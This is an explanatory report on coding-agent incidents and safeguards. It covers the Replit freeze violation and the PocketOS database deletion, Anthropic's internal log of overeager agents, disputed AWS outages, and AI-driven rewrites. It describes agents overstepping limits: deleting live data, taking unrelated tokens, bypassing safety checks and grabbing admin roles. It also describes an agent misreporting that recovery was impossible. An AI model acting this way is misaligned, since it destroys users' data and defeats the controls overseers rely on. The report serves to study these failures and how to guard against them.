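In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds applications from plain-language requests and hosts them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was not supposed to change anything.

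The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests no such mode existed at the time. The agent could also reach live data while it was supposed to be doing development work. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", and Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

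The gate was therefore only an instruction, and nothing enforced it. A separate development database would have protected the records even though the agent ignored the freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. A user who believed the agent might have given up on records that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he should also have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database.

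### PocketOS: a token with too much power

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that its login details didn't match.
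2. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. It used the token to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request named a *volume*, the storage that held the data.
4. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The whole deletion took nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

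The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped the companies reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the post while the data still seemed lost. In the hosting company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway later recovered all of it. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much was Railway's fault. Crane says that every token gave full access and that Railway kept backups only on the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Abdelwahab also confirms the most important technical point, that a person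 who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect immediately.

Several safeguards failed together. Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited destructive steps without a request, but the model could disregard these written rules. The token allowed far more than its purpose required, and the hosting service had no confirmation step. Crane doesn't mention a permission prompt from Cursor. If one had appeared, it would have contained the word `volumeDelete` and an identification number. A careful reader could have seen that the agent was about to delete something, but not that it was the live database.

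When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model writes such explanations after the fact, and they may be plausible without giving the actual cause. The deletion request and the token's reach are better established, because Railway confirmed both.

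Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, no matter how they are requested. Like YoloFS, the delay lets people undo a mistake even if nobody caught it beforehand.

### Similar accidents later in 2026

A stronger model made the same kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. The login example imagined this kind of accident. The agent had unrestricted access, so the missing gate was again a limit on access.

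In a case from September, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 450 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the mishandling of junctions, which are entries in one folder that lead to another folder elsewhere on the computer. If a deletion follows the junction instead of removing only the entry, it destroys files outside the folder named in the command. A person approving the command would see the first folder's name but might not know that the second was at risk, and interrupting the agent wouldn't save much at that speed.

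The risk extends beyond software projects. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a television production's server and wiped a finished season in October. It may not have been a coding agent, but it too had broad access and no supervision.

### What Anthropic recorded inside the company

Companies rarely publish their own accidents and near misses. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has described some entries. Besides the deleted branches mentioned earlier, these include an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and another trying to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeager agents. The table combines examples that Anthropic adapted from the log in March 2026 with actions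 that, according to its August announcement, its classifier stopped.

| Situation | What the agent tried |
|---|---|
| A task failed with a login error | It searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens |
| A deployment failed a safety check | It repeated the command with an option that skips the check |
| An upload to an internal drive failed | It tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site |
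| A user said "cancel my job" | It chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it |
| A user asked for read-only access to billing data | It chose a role with full administrative control of the account |

In another long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

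After the login error, the failed safety check and the failed upload, the agent looked for a way round the obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did a month after Anthropic described the pattern. Such overeagerness is hard to separate from usefulness, because developers want an agent to try something else when a command fails. The agent may also try to get round a refused permission, and the instruction not to get round a block is only text that the model may disregard.

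The examples are good evidence that agents take overeager actions even when their users are experts. They can't show how well the classifier works, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate what the classifier blocks. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's March test, in which the classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions.

### When the role of AI is in dispute

In December 2025, an outage interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro agent had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

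Amazon rejects this explanation. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. It calls the report of a second AWS incident entirely false. Amazon also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

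Both explanations could be true. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and excessive permissions may have allowed it to. Without a record of the commands and approvals, outsiders can't tell whether a person authorised the deletion or what that person saw. They can tell that one check was missing, because Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

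A second dispute concerned outages of Amazon's shopping website and app in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

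If Amazon's version is right, no approval gate for agents would have applied, because a person carried out the action. The engineer was in effect the reviewer of the advice. Checking the advice against the same wiki would only have confirmed it, which is another case of a check containing the error it is supposed to catch.

Other outages have no established connection to coding agents. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, cites the large AWS disruption of October 2025. Its published cause was a timing fault in an automated system that manages network addresses, with no AI-written code involved. Hall warns that blaming every outage on a language model hides the specific mechanism that made it possible.

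The outages that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November 2026 don't belong in a count of agent accidents. In the same week, a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its own outage did not stem from AI. AI was indirectly involved because organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws it had found. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs, which is different from an agent breaking a live system.

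### Changes that work separately and damage the whole

An agent can also harm a project without deleting anything. 37signals, a small software company, used AI heavily in the later stages of developing Basecamp 5, its project management product. In the company's July 2026 podcast *AI challenges in software development*, co-founder David Heinemeier Hansson explains that designers began building working features themselves by prompting a model. Previously, they had to wait for a programmer, sometimes for weeks, before they could try an idea.

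The features worked, and a couple of times the company merged them directly. This left it with technical debt, meaning code that runs but makes later work harder. Hansson says that models don't push back on a request as a colleague would, and may write 700 lines where 35 would do. A designer who builds 20 features by prompting is unlikely to end up with a coherent program. Fixing one thing could also break three others.

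The missing approval step in this case was code review by someone who knew the whole program. 37signals now expects designers and junior programmers to have a more senior colleague review changes to the main program code. The reviewer may keep the idea and the visual design but throw away the code if it would slow the program down, weaken its structure or create a security problem. Hansson finds this easier than rejecting a colleague's own work, because nobody has spent weeks writing the discarded code.

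Hansson still considers the trade worthwhile and thinks AI made Basecamp 5 a lot better. This is one founder's judgement of his own company's product, but it is useful evidence about maintenance because the code that caused the trouble would have passed a test of whether the feature works.

Reviewing each change doesn't fully solve the problem either. Google Cloud published a team's account of a week in which the team's pull requests depended on one another. The first couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Reviewers approved some changes while related ones waited. By the end of the week, the main version was broken and nobody could test the program as a whole. An agent working from the previous day's code could also call a function that a colleague had since renamed. Each reviewer might have correctly judged the diff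 they were given, because the fault was in how the changes fitted together.

### Two large rewrites that succeeded

Agents have also completed projects that few teams would have attempted before. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days.

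GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). One engineer drove most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

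At these speeds, the people directing the work can't have read every line carefully. Bun's 535,000 lines in 11 days come to almost 49,000 a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour working day. GitHub's pace was slower, at roughly 10,000 lines per working day, but still far too fast for one reader. Each member of a team of ten would have had to read about 1,000 lines a day on top of any other work. People could decide what to build, divide up the work, investigate failures and read the riskiest parts, but they needed some other way to check most of the code.

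An agent's work is unusually easy to check when the task is a rewrite. The old program already defines most of what the new one should do, so the agent has less room to misread a request, and engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Bun runs JavaScript, so JavaScript tests can run unchanged on both the Zig and Rust versions. Tests written for the old version also can't reflect a misunderstanding that arose during the port. Rust's compiler adds another check, because it rejects mismatched data types and, in ordinary Rust code, many memory errors.

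In other projects, these checks could miss faults that a faithful rewrite copies from the old program. If a company ported the web application from the login example, the new version would keep the phone app's unprotected password check, and every comparison between the versions would agree. The checks also can't be used on a new feature, because it has no old version to compare with. This is one reason 37signals could have such a different experience with models from the same period.

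The makers of both rewrites also had reason to publicise their success. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells the agent whose software it rebuilt. Teams that abandon a rewrite are less likely to write about it, so these two cases show that such projects can succeed, but not how often. Speed and cost are also poor guides to the faults that users will find later, or to how easily engineers can maintain hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no person wrote.
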